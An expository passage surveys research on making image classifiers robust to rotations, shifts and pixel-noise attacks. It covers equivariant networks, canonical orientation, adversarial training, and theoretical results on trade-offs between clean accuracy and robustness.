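Some of the advantage may come from Yang and colleagues choosing the λ that gave the best grid accuracy on the test images, which favours the methods that use λ. But the penalised methods did better over a wide range of λ values, and the six-point gain on CIFAR-10 is much larger than the standard errors of about 0.3 points. The grid also misses some failures. When they tested 7,500 versions of each image, grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by a further 1.3 to 2.5 points in the three cases they checked, with the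 smallest drop for the penalised network.

Gradient search worked well for training, even though it was a poor way to test robustness. One CIFAR-10 network trained with five-step gradient search and no penalty scored 89.9% against the same gradient attack but only 69.7% on the grid. Adding a KL penalty to gradient search training produced the best CIFAR-10 result in the table, possibly because training uses each image many times and can benefit from any difficult version the search finds, while a reliable test needs to find a failure whenever one exists.

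### Networks with the symmetry built in

A network layer is equivariant to a transformation if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way. An ordinary convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts because it slides the same filter over the whole image. If a cat in the image moves two pixels to the left, so do the filter's responses. A group-equivariant network such as G-ResNet extends this by applying each filter in four orientations, a quarter turn apart, and in mirror image. Rotating the image by a quarter turn then only rearranges the responses. If a later layer averages over the arrangements, the classification stays the same.

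This guarantee doesn't cover a 20-degree rotation. Without rotated training images, G-ResNet had a grid accuracy of 16.9% on CIFAR-10. With them it reached 71.6%, compared with 58.3% for the ordinary network trained on random copies. It also had the highest clean accuracy of the methods trained on rotated images. Some of its advantage may come from its greater depth, 44 layers instead of 32. An ordinary network with a KL penalty on random copies had higher grid accuracy than G-ResNet but lower clean accuracy. The two approaches can be combined, which Yang and colleagues suggest for future work.

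Spatial transformers and equivariant transformers instead use a small additional network that estimates how an image has been transformed and tries to undo it. On SVHN, both also depended heavily on rotated training images. When trained on those images, they did about as well as the ordinary network trained on random copies.

Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a smaller range, with rotations up to 10 degrees and shifts up to 3 pixels. They measured the average share of transformations that fool a network, a less demanding test than the worst case. On MNIST, with about 34,000 parameters per network, this share was 6.2% for an ordinary network, 3.4% for a group-equivariant one, and 20.5% for a Harmonic Network, whose filters are designed to be equivariant to rotations by any angle. The Harmonic Network did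 worse than the ordinary one even on rotations alone (4.8% against 1.2%), so making the layers equivariant to more rotations did not make the classifier more robust.

On CIFAR-10, Dumont and colleagues report that the failure rate dropped from 88.4% for an ordinary network to 70.1% for G-ResNet. The 88.4% is suspicious, which casts doubt on what otherwise looks like the strongest result for equivariance. Shifts of up to 3 pixels alone fooled the ordinary network 88.8% of the time, whereas a network that Engstrom and colleagues trained without random crops still classified 82% of randomly shifted photographs correctly. Dumont and colleagues also found that "bird" was the only class whose images all resisted the transformations, and infer that the network had learned nearly invariant features for birds. A simpler explanation is that it classified almost every transformed image as "bird", perhaps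 because of a fault in how the images were processed. With ten equally common classes, that would produce a failure rate of about 90%.

### Turning every image to a standard orientation

If rotation doesn't matter, a program can remove it before the image reaches the network. The set of all rotated versions of an image is called its orbit. In *Training or Architecture?*, Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021) select one member of the orbit by a fixed rule and pass only that one to the classifier.

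Their rule uses the brightness gradient, an arrow at each point of the image pointing in the direction brightness increases fastest. The program blurs the image slightly, averages the arrows along two circles around the centre, and rotates the image until the average arrow points up. Turning the picture by 50 degrees beforehand turns the average arrow by 50 degrees too, so the program ends up with the same upright version. The method works with any network and adds very little computation.

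The invariance is exact for an ideal, continuous image. Real images consist of pixels, so rotating one means estimating new pixel values from neighbouring ones, which loses some detail. If the arrows nearly cancel out, a small error can also change the chosen orientation a lot.

Gandikota and colleagues tested rotations through the full 360 degrees in one-degree steps, without shifts. This is a much harder range than 30 degrees, so the results are not comparable with those in the previous table. For CIFAR-10 they were:

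| Method | Unmodified | Average rotation | Worst rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.0% | 40.1% | 1.3% |
| Random rotations | 85.5% | 76.0% | 44.7% |
| Random rotations of some images, several interpolation methods | 92.4% | 82.2% | 48.1% |
| Worst-of-10 | 69.3% | 68.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst-of-10, KL penalty | 72.3% | 70.3% | 51.1% |
| Worst-of-10, logit pairing | 71.3% | 70.3% | 52.3% |
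| Standard orientation | 88.0% | 84.1% | 68.6% |
| Standard orientation, random rotations | 85.4% | 81.8% | 71.1% |

Standard orientation clearly had the highest worst-case accuracy, even without rotated training images. Worst-of-10 training had little advantage here over the better kind of random augmentation, and its clean accuracy was 23 points lower. On a set of bird photographs, standard orientation reached 58.8% in the worst case, compared with 43.6% for the best of the other methods. The differences were much smaller for images of skin lesions, which have no natural upright position. The ordinary network had a worst-case accuracy of 82.5%, and standard orientation with random rotations raised it to 88.6%.

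The interpolation method, which determines how a rotation fills in the new pixels, has a large effect on accuracy. With standard orientation but no rotated training images, worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 68.6% when the tester blended neighbouring pixels and 34.6% when they copied the nearest one. Training on rotations made with several interpolation methods raised the nearest-pixel accuracy to 61.8%.

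Yang and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained one network to predict an image's rotation and shift, then passed the corrected image to a classifier. Grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 83% to 84%, higher than with any other method they tried. But they got this result by subtracting the predicted transformation from the true one and applying only the remainder to the original image, which a deployed classifier never has. When they corrected the transformed image itself, grid accuracy fell to between 43% and 45%, because the image had gone through two rounds of interpolation and cropping.

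Objects stored as lists of 3D points don't have this problem, because a program can rotate their coordinates without resampling. Gandikota and colleagues aligned each object's main axes with the coordinate axes. A network trained on random rotations and tested on aligned objects had the same accuracy, 78.5%, on unmodified objects, on average across rotations, and in the worst case. Without alignment, a network trained on random rotations had a worst-case accuracy of 28.9%.

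Exact invariance can also be a disadvantage, because rotating every image to a standard orientation removes all information about its original angle. A 6 and a 9 can become the same image, an invariance-based failure that further training cannot fix. For digits, a penalty over a limited range of rotations is safer, since it can cover 30 degrees and leave out 180. For skin lesions or cells under a microscope, where every angle is equally valid, a standard orientation is more natural.

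## Does ignoring irrelevant features cost accuracy?

Networks trained to ignore small rotations often classify ordinary images about as well as before, but networks trained to ignore pixel noise classify them worse. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls further as the perturbation bound grows. Tsipras and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 92.2% after ordinary training, and 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% after adversarial training with bounds of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Using clean images for half of every training batch did not eliminate the drop in accuracy. At 8/255, it raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

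Accuracy may fall because the features that the network ignores carry real evidence about the label, because the training set is too small, or because the classifier is too simple to be both accurate and robust. Assuming unlimited data rules out the small training set and makes the other two causes easier to see.

### A task in which robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues construct a task with one strong feature and d weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

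$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases},\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

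An attacker with a bound of 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. Their average is then centred on −0.03y, and the weak features have exactly the distribution they would have in the other class, so no classifier can detect the change.

The loss of accuracy follows from this. Let A be a classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is correct, and B its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is misleading. Its clean error is pA + (1 − p)B. Now consider an attacked input from class +1 whose strong feature is correct. It looks exactly like a clean input from class −1 whose strong feature is misleading. On those inputs the classifier answers −1 except when it makes an error, so it gets the attacked input right only at rate B. By the same reasoning, it gets attacked inputs with a misleading strong feature right only at rate A. (Both rates are averages over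 the two classes.) If the clean error is at most δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\; pB+(1-p)A\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)B+pA\big]\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The middle step requires only p ≥ ½. With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. The classifier sign(x₁) has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

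The proof holds for any classifier and any amount of data, so a larger network or training set would not remove the trade-off. The training method can, however, affect where a classifier falls on it. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, when the weak features are slightly stronger, a standard linear method has over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training, the same method uses only x₁, and its clean and robust accuracy are both p.

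They found a similar pattern in a linear classifier that separates 5s from 7s in MNIST. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. They then ran ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. With few pixels, this classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one, and adding pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness. So, at least in this small case, removing weakly correlated features before training can improve robustness more than adversarial training does.

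### When the most robust classifier is also the most accurate

Yang and colleagues prove the opposite result for changes such as small rotations. Like Theorem 1, their Theorem 2 assumes that every image belongs to exactly one transformation set and that the available classifiers include every invariant one. It also assumes that all images in a set have the same label probabilities, so once we know which set an image comes from, knowing which version we have gives no more information about the label.

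Under these conditions, a classifier that minimises the robust loss also minimises the ordinary loss.

To see why, start with a classifier that has the lowest possible ordinary loss, and suppose it makes different predictions for two photographs of the same house number taken at different angles. The label probabilities are the same for both photographs, so whichever prediction has the lower expected loss for one also has it for the other. We can use that prediction throughout the set without increasing the ordinary loss. Doing this for every set gives an invariant classifier f* that still has the lowest ordinary loss. Let f_rob be a classifier with the lowest robust loss. Then

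$$L_{\text{ord}}(f_{\text{rob}})\;\le\;L_{\text{rob}}(f_{\text{rob}})\;\le\;L_{\text{rob}}(f^*)\;=\;L_{\text{ord}}(f^*).$$

The first inequality holds because the loss on the worst version of an image is at least as high as the loss on the original. The second holds because f_rob minimises the robust loss, and the equality holds because f* gives every version of an image the same output. Since f* has the lowest ordinary loss, f_rob must have the same ordinary loss.

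Each condition matters. If the sets overlapped, changing the prediction on one set could make the predictions on another worse. If the available classifiers were too limited, f* might not be among them. And if the label probabilities varied within a set, a single prediction for the whole set would ignore evidence about the label.

Yang and colleagues also show that if every version in a set occurs in the data and the loss meets a technical condition, every classifier with the lowest ordinary loss is invariant. With unlimited data of this kind, ordinary training alone would produce an invariant classifier.

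Norm balls, the regions of all perturbations within ε, overlap, so they violate the theorem's requirement that sets be disjoint. The overlap would be harmless if images of different classes were always more than 2ε apart. We could then merge all the overlapping balls around one class into a single set with a constant label and apply the theorem to these merged sets.

The serious problem arises when the balls around inputs with different label probabilities overlap, as they do in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. For a typical input whose strong feature is correct, all the features together favour the right label by about a billion to one. After a shift of 0.06 in each weak feature, they favour the wrong label by over three million to one. A robust classifier has to give both inputs the same label even though their features favour opposite labels.

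### House numbers and photographs

The house numbers in SVHN come close to meeting the conditions. The photographs already vary in angle, and a rotation of up to 30 degrees doesn't change which digit a person reads. Clean accuracy was 95.48% after ordinary training and 96.03% after training on the hardest of ten rotated and shifted copies. The gain is small but more than three times its standard error over five training runs. Adding the squared-distance penalty raised clean accuracy to 96.53%. The ordinary network had already trained on random shifts of up to four pixels, so most of the gain probably comes from the rotations.

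Training on one random copy of each image instead lowered clean accuracy to 93.97%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes the best possible classifier, not the one a particular training run will find. Adding a KL penalty with the same kind of copy gave 96.2%, so the random copies themselves were adequate.

Ignoring rotation suits CIFAR-10 less well, since people usually photograph trucks and horses upright. Training on the hardest copies alone left clean accuracy almost unchanged, and adding a penalty lowered it by more than a percentage point. But when Yang and colleagues trained on both the original images and the hardest copies, clean accuracy rose from 92.1% to 93.4%, although accuracy on the worst rotation was three points lower. The same mixture raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, from 70.2% to 73.0%. So learning to ignore rotation doesn't have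 to lower clean accuracy on photographs either, but the result depends on the training method.

### Correct copies that raise the error

With limited data, even a harmless invariance can make a classifier worse. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) shows this with linear regression, where the prediction is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ and the labels contain no noise. Large networks have enough parameters to fit their training data in many ways, and training picks one of them. The regression picks the exact fit with the smallest norm (the smallest sum of squared parameters).

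Suppose the true θ₁ is 1 and the true θ₂ is 0, so x₂ is irrelevant. The only training input is (0, 0, 1). It determines θ₃ but not the other two parameters, so the minimum-norm rule sets both of them to 0. Suppose also that in the test data the inputs are uncorrelated, x₁² averages 1 and x₂² averages 10. The average squared error is then 1, all of it from setting θ₁ to 0 instead of 1.

If we now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, 1, any pair of parameters with θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 fits it, and the pair with the smallest norm is ½ and ½. The estimate of θ₁ has improved, but the predictor now uses the irrelevant x₂, which varies a lot, so the error rises to ¼·1 + ¼·10 = 2.75.

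In general, if λ₁ and λ₂ are the average squares of x₁ and x₂ and θ₁ + θ₂ is positive, the extra input raises the error exactly when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1-3\theta_2)>\lambda_1(3\theta_1-\theta_2).$$

The calculation has an exact solution, so failed optimisation can't be the cause. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, 2019) makes the same point about an earlier construction.

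Adding an altered copy of the first input can also increase the error, although the extra input in this example isn't such a copy. Consider a variation that isn't from the paper. Suppose only x₁ matters, so the true parameters are (1, 0, 0), and the training input is (1, 1, 0) with label 1. The minimum-norm fit is (½, ½, 0). The copy (1, 2, 1) changes only the two irrelevant inputs and correctly keeps the label. To fit both, the parameters must satisfy θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 and θ₂ + θ₃ = 0, and the minimum-norm solution is (⅔, ⅓, −⅓). If x₃ has an average square of 10 and the other inputs have an average square of 1, adding the copy raises the error from 0.5 to 1.33.

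The problem arises because the copy changed x₂ and x₃ together. The easiest way to make the predictor ignore that change is to give x₂ and x₃ opposite weights, which makes it start to depend on x₃. Two copies, one changing x₂ and the other changing x₃, would have forced both weights to zero and recovered the true parameters exactly.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove a general formula for the change in error. Let v be the part of the true parameters that the extra data adds to the estimate, w the part that remains unknown, and Σ the matrix of average products of the inputs. Then

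$$\text{error before}-\text{error after}=v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v.$$

The first term, the benefit of learning v, is never negative. The second can be negative, because the minimum-norm rule may fit the new data by changing the estimate along directions where it was already close to correct. In the example with the extra input (1, 1, 0), the terms are 2.75 and −4.5. The extra data can't raise the error if all inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, if the data determine every parameter, or if the extra data are a single input along one of Σ's principal directions.

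The paper's other illustration is a smooth curve fitted to a staircase. With a few training points, the fit is a straight line that follows the overall slope well. Adding slightly shifted copies of those points, which correctly describe the flat steps, forces the curve to be flat around each point. The smoothest curve that does this fits the staircase's overall shape badly at the far ends, where there is little data.

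If this explained the whole accuracy-robustness trade-off, the loss of clean accuracy would vanish as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did shrink on CIFAR-10 with more labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had found almost the reverse, though mainly on MNIST: adversarial training helped on small training sets and hurt on larger ones. Both results could be parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Min and colleagues in which, for small perturbations, the gap first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing. For perturbations large enough to change the true label, the gap never closes.

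### Using unlabelled images

Robust self-training adds unlabelled images to the training data. A developer first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and uses it to label the others. The developer then trains a second classifier on all the images, using an ordinary loss for matching the labels and a robust loss for still matching them when the images are perturbed.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that a version of this method removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise. The method considers only predictors that fit the labelled data and whose predictions the allowed perturbations never change. It picks the one whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary predictor's. These predictors form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that also contains the true predictor. Moving from a point outside a plane to the nearest point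 on it never increases the distance to any other point on the plane. The new predictor's error is therefore no larger than the ordinary predictor's, and because the new predictor ignores the perturbations, its robust error is no larger than its ordinary error.

The method gives parameters of (11/12, 1/12, −1/12) when applied to the altered copy (1, 2, 1), with the same joint change allowed on every input. The error is 0.08, compared with 0.5 for ordinary training and 1.33 for plain augmentation. Unlabelled inputs help because they show that x₃ varies a lot and that giving it weight increases the error. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of unlabelled inputs.

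Raghunathan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images. The next table gives the results for pixel perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust loss only on unlabelled images | Yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
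| Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Compared with plain adversarial training, robust self-training raised clean accuracy by 4.5 percentage points and robust accuracy by 12.7 points. Using the unlabelled images only in the robust loss left clean accuracy at 83.2%, so the ordinary loss on those images seems to matter, as the theory predicts.

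The method did not eliminate the trade-off at this bound. Clean accuracy was 3.4 points lower than with ordinary training and 4.6 points lower than with ordinary self-training. The second comparison is fairer because both methods use the same unlabelled images. Raghunathan and colleagues report that at smaller bounds, robust self-training had better clean accuracy than ordinary training at every training-set size they tried.

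Training for robustness to rotations and shifts did not reduce clean accuracy. Using a different network, Raghunathan and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 94.6% after ordinary training and 95.0% after training on the hardest of ten copies. Robust self-training raised clean accuracy further, to 95.8%, and raised accuracy on the worst rotation from 73.9% to 75.1%.

Researchers are still working on the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to pixel noise. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Alignment* that using smaller perturbations on training images near the decision boundary improved clean accuracy with almost no effect on robustness, which suggests that part of the usual accuracy loss is avoidable.

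### Is the classifier too simple?

Another possible reason for the loss is that an accurate and robust classifier exists but is too complex for the networks in use. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives a task with n features, each of which equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. With n = 10,000, the sign of their sum matches the label about 97.7% of the time. But the sum is typically about 200 away from zero, and an attacker who can change each feature by ½ can shift it by 5,000, which is almost always enough to reverse its sign.

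A linear classifier that uses a single feature resists this attack but is only 51% accurate. Using more features makes a linear classifier more accurate on clean inputs but easier to attack. A classifier that first rounds every feature to +1 or −1 avoids this trade-off. Rounding completely undoes the perturbation, so the classifier's robust accuracy is also 97.7%. The trade-off here comes from allowing only linear classifiers, which is too small a set in the terms of Yang and colleagues' theorem.

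In Nakkiran's other example, robust classification takes far more computation than rounding. Part of the input is a string of bits z, and the label is g(z), where g takes exponential time to compute. The input also encodes the label in a tiny signal that a small perturbation can erase. An ordinary classifier uses this signal and makes no errors. A robust classifier also exists, but it has to compute g, which no practical network could do.

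Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that limits on what networks can represent explain the trade-off in practice. Their better evidence is that the loss of accuracy shrinks with more labelled data, since such a limit would remain however much data the network had. They also argue that large networks can fit even randomly labelled training data. This isn't decisive, because a network can memorise a training set without being able to represent the right function on new inputs, and Nakkiran's second example depends on that difference.

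Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, take up Nakkiran's view, which they describe as blaming the loss of accuracy on an insufficiently complex class of classifiers. They then ask how much accuracy is lost if any classifier at all is allowed. They compare the region that the most robust classifier assigns to one class with the region that the Bayes-optimal classifier assigns to it. Their measure is the Hausdorff distance, roughly the furthest that any point of one region lies from the other. For a bound of ε, the distance within a limited area is at most

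$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ if the boundary may have corners},\qquad C\varepsilon\ \text{ if it is smooth},$$

where C depends on the data distribution but not on ε. Earlier work had proved only that the distance shrinks like ε to the power 1/(d + 2), which is almost no guarantee in high dimensions.

The effect on the error rate can be even smaller. Near the best boundary the two classes are almost equally likely, so choosing the less likely one adds little error. Misplacing the boundary by a distance t therefore adds an error at most proportional to t², which gives ε² in the smooth case and ε in the case with corners.

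This seems to contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which covers every classifier, though Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear ones. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues assume continuous densities, whereas the strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues' task takes only two values. Morris and colleagues also consider what happens as ε shrinks for a fixed distribution. When the Tsipras task has 10,000 weak features, about half of the inputs with a correct strong feature lie within 0.035 of the best boundary, so a tiny shift can change a large share of the answers.

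Photographs are far from meeting the conditions of the new result. In the smooth case, the constant C typically grows in proportion to the number of dimensions d, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. With finite data, the guarantee requires at least about (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples, which is more than 10^6,900 images at ε = 8/255, ignoring constants. The result shows that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently flexible classifier loses little accuracy to a small enough perturbation, but it doesn't explain the results on CIFAR-10.

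### Irrelevant or merely fragile

Whether ignoring a feature reduces accuracy depends more on what the feature adds to the other evidence than on how easily an attacker can change it. The angle of a house number adds nothing, so ignoring it doesn't reduce accuracy once there is enough data. The tiny signal in Nakkiran's second example also adds nothing for a classifier that can compute g from the rest of the input, so ignoring it requires more computation but doesn't reduce accuracy.

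A perturbation bound does not distinguish faint but relevant features from noise. A hairline fracture in an X-ray, for example, may be only a few brightness levels darker than the bone around it, so a small perturbation can erase it. A classifier that is robust to that perturbation cannot use the crack and will miss real fractures.

The weak features in the task of Tsipras and colleagues could be of either kind. Suppose the recorded label y is the truth, such as a diagnosis that a later scan confirmed. The weak features are real evidence, and the robust classifier loses nearly five percentage points of accuracy that a patient would care about. Now suppose the truth is sign(x₁), and the weak features only reflect how somebody collected and labelled the data. The robust classifier is always right, and the 5% of test inputs it appears to get wrong have incorrect labels. For the same reason,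 randomising lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 99.0% in the model of Tramèr and colleagues, even though the resulting classifier always agreed with the oracle. The data are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from the measured loss of clean accuracy which kind of feature the classifier ignores.

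## Can one classifier ignore both rotation and pixel noise?

People easily ignore both small rotations and faint pixel noise, so the two goals are compatible. But a network trained on both changes usually resists each one less well than a network trained on that change alone.

### One change or both at once

Suppose an attacker can alter a photograph of a cat with any of the 775 rotations and shifts in the grid of Engstrom and colleagues, or with noise of up to 8/255. If the attack is a union, the attacker has to choose. The classifier may receive a tilted cat or a noisy upright cat, but never a noisy tilted one. If the attack is a composition, the attacker can tilt the cat and then add noise to the tilted picture. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, define the reachable images as

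$$A_{\text{union}}(x)=B(x,\varepsilon)\cup\{T(x)\},\qquad A_{\text{comp}}(x)=\bigcup_{T} B(T(x),\varepsilon),$$

where T runs over the allowed rotations and shifts, and B(x, ε) contains every image within ε of x. Every image in the union is also in the composition, with either the noise or the rotation set to zero. Accuracy against the composition therefore can't be higher than against the union.

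If a classifier ignored rotation, fooling it with noise would be about equally hard whether or not the attacker rotated the picture first. This follows from a point in *Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021). Suppose an attacker adds noise to a sideways picture of a cat. Turning the picture upright turns the noise too, but doesn't make it any larger. A rotation-invariant classifier gives both pictures the same answer, so if no noise within ε can fool it on the upright cat, none can fool it on the sideways one. (This is only approximately true for a 20-degree rotation, because the pixels have to be resampled.) A network that does much worse when the attacker rotates the picture before adding noise has probably learned to recognise clean rotated photographs without learning to ignore rotation in general.

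### Why resisting one change can expose another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, study the conflict in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. In the numerical version given earlier, a strong feature of +1 or −1 matches the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features each average 0.03 in the label's direction. One attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. Another has an ℓ1 bound, which limits the sum of the sizes of all its changes to 2.

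The ℓ1 attacker can reverse the strong feature by using its whole budget of 2, but that budget hardly affects the sum of the weak features, which is typically about 300. The noise attacker can't reverse the strong feature, but it can shift the sum of the weak ones by 600, which is typically enough to reverse the sum's sign. Neither kind of feature is therefore reliable against both attackers.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier's error rates against the two attacks average at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. The noise attacker can take an input from class +1 whose strong feature is correct and make its weak features look like those of class −1. The ℓ1 attacker can take an input from class −1 whose strong feature is correct and reverse that feature. Both inputs now have a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of class −1. They look the same but have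 opposite labels, so any answer is wrong for one of them. Inputs with a misleading strong feature pair up in the same way.

For rotations and shifts, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid and let the attacker move the strong feature to one of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 49. If a classifier relies on the strong feature, a shift can hide it among the others, and if it ignores those positions and uses the remaining weak features, noise can reverse them. The error averaged over the two attacks is at least ½ − O(1/√N), so it approaches chance as N grows.

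These theorems apply to every classifier, but only in a task where no feature remains useful under both attacks. Photographs probably do contain features that remain useful, such as the overall shape of a cat, because people can still classify the attacked images correctly.

A conflict can also arise because the classifier is too simple. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, analyse circular shifts, where pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite one. A linear classifier that ignores such shifts can use only an image's total brightness. Suppose images of 1,024 pixels are grey (0) except for one dot, which is bright (+1) in one class and dark (−1) in the other. The total brightness is +1 or −1, and changing every pixel by just over 1/1,024 reverses its sign. A nonlinear classifier could find the pixel furthest from grey and check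 whether it is bright or dark, which would ignore shifts and withstand any change of less than ½ per pixel.

### Wider rotations and larger noise

Kamath and colleagues adapt the same artificial task to rotations by giving the weak features a pattern of signs. Weak feature t has mean 2c_t·y/√d, where c_t is +1 or −1, and any two shifted versions of the pattern differ in at least three-eighths of their positions. A rotation moves the weak features around in a circle and leaves the strong feature in place, like the centre pixel of an image. The most accurate classifier for unrotated inputs gets at least 97% of them right but at most 85% of rotated ones, so high accuracy on unrotated inputs doesn't guarantee robustness to rotation.

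Their main theorem states that if a classifier's error rate under noise is at most q, its accuracy on rotated inputs is at most qp/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the strong feature is correct. They conclude that a classifier cannot be highly robust to both. This doesn't seem to follow, though the paper doesn't raise the objection. At p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time under either attack, because rotation doesn't move that feature and the noise is too small to reverse it.

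In this task, robustness to noise guarantees robustness to rotation. Rotating the pattern changes each weak feature's average by at most 4/√d, the same bound that the supplement to *Can we have it all?* sets on the noise. The noise attacker can therefore imitate any rotation. The theorem is the known trade-off between accuracy and robustness to noise, applied to rotated data.

The experiments are better evidence of a conflict. When Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on wider ranges of random rotations, the networks' answers became more stable under rotation and less stable under noise. In networks trained on rotations of up to 180 degrees, noise of just 2/255 changed more than half of the answers. Kamath and colleagues report the same trend on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and in group-equivariant networks. But none of these networks had been trained against noise,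 so they had little resistance to lose. The next table includes networks that had been, and gives CIFAR-10 accuracy on unmodified images, on images randomly rotated by up to 180 degrees, and against PGD noise of 8/255.

| Training | Unmodified | Rotated | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.1% |
| Random rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
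| Adversarial, on rotated images | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Adversarial, then random rotations | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| Random rotations, then adversarial | 81.0% | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| Random rotations, then curriculum | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

Adding rotations to adversarial training lowered robust accuracy by 12 percentage points and clean accuracy by 25. Training on rotation and pixel noise one after the other didn't help, because the network lost what it had learned first.

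The curriculum in the last row starts with rotations of up to 120 degrees and noise of 2/255, and increases both in steps to 180 degrees and 8/255. It did better on all three measures than adversarial training on rotated images, but was far behind each specialised network on that network's own test. Most of the benefit seems to come from starting with weak noise. Without the initial training on rotations, increasing only the noise gave 61.1% on rotated images, while increasing only the rotations gave 55.5%.

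It is less clear whether noise training alone makes a network worse at handling rotation. Kamath and colleagues found that fewer answers stayed the same after a random rotation as the noise bound grew, but the table shows almost no change in accuracy on rotated images (34.0% and 33.1%). Rowe and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy from 25.9% to 18.5% for the worst rotation and shift in a grid, whereas the averages that Tramèr and Boneh report imply a rise from 5.9% to about 9%.

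Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, found a much larger drop, from 57.3% to 18.9%, averaged over attacks of several strengths. But they searched for rotations by following the gradient, which can badly overestimate an ordinary network's robustness, so the 57.3% may be too high. Whether two kinds of robustness conflict also depends on which two they are. In the same paper, noise training raised accuracy from 9.3% to 72.3% against "flow" attacks, which move pixels slightly within small regions of the image.

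### Training against several attacks

Tramèr and Boneh train against a union in two ways. The "max" strategy runs every attack on each training image and uses the result with the highest loss. The "avg" strategy averages the losses of all the results.

"Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations" tested CIFAR-10 networks against the union of two attacks, meaning that the attacker could choose either one for each image. One attack added noise of up to 4/255 per pixel, and the other rotated the image by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to 3 pixels. A network trained only on noise had a robust accuracy of 71.0% against noise, and a network trained only on rotations and shifts had about 83% against those. A single network could reach 71.0% against the union if the two kinds of robustness didn't conflict and every image that resisted noise also resisted rotation. Training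 on the more damaging attack for each image (the max strategy) reached 65.7%, and training on both attacks (the avg strategy) reached 65.2%. On MNIST, the separate networks had 91.4% and 94.6% against the attacks they were trained on, and the best combined network had 83.8% against the union.

Training against three kinds of noise on MNIST, with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 bounds, did much worse, reaching only about 50% robust accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh attribute part of this to a shortcut that works against ℓ∞ noise. The network's first layer learns to output zero for every pixel below a threshold, so noise on the black background has no effect. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels over the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so a gradient search won't find this attack. Training then uses only failed attacks and doesn't correct the weakness, while attacks that don't use gradients still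 succeed.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, a 2019 paper on the same problem, warned that some of Tramèr and Boneh's accuracies might fall if the attacks restarted from several random points. But Tramèr and Boneh's paper describes 20 restarts on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST for its main gradient attacks, so this is probably not a serious problem for the figures above.

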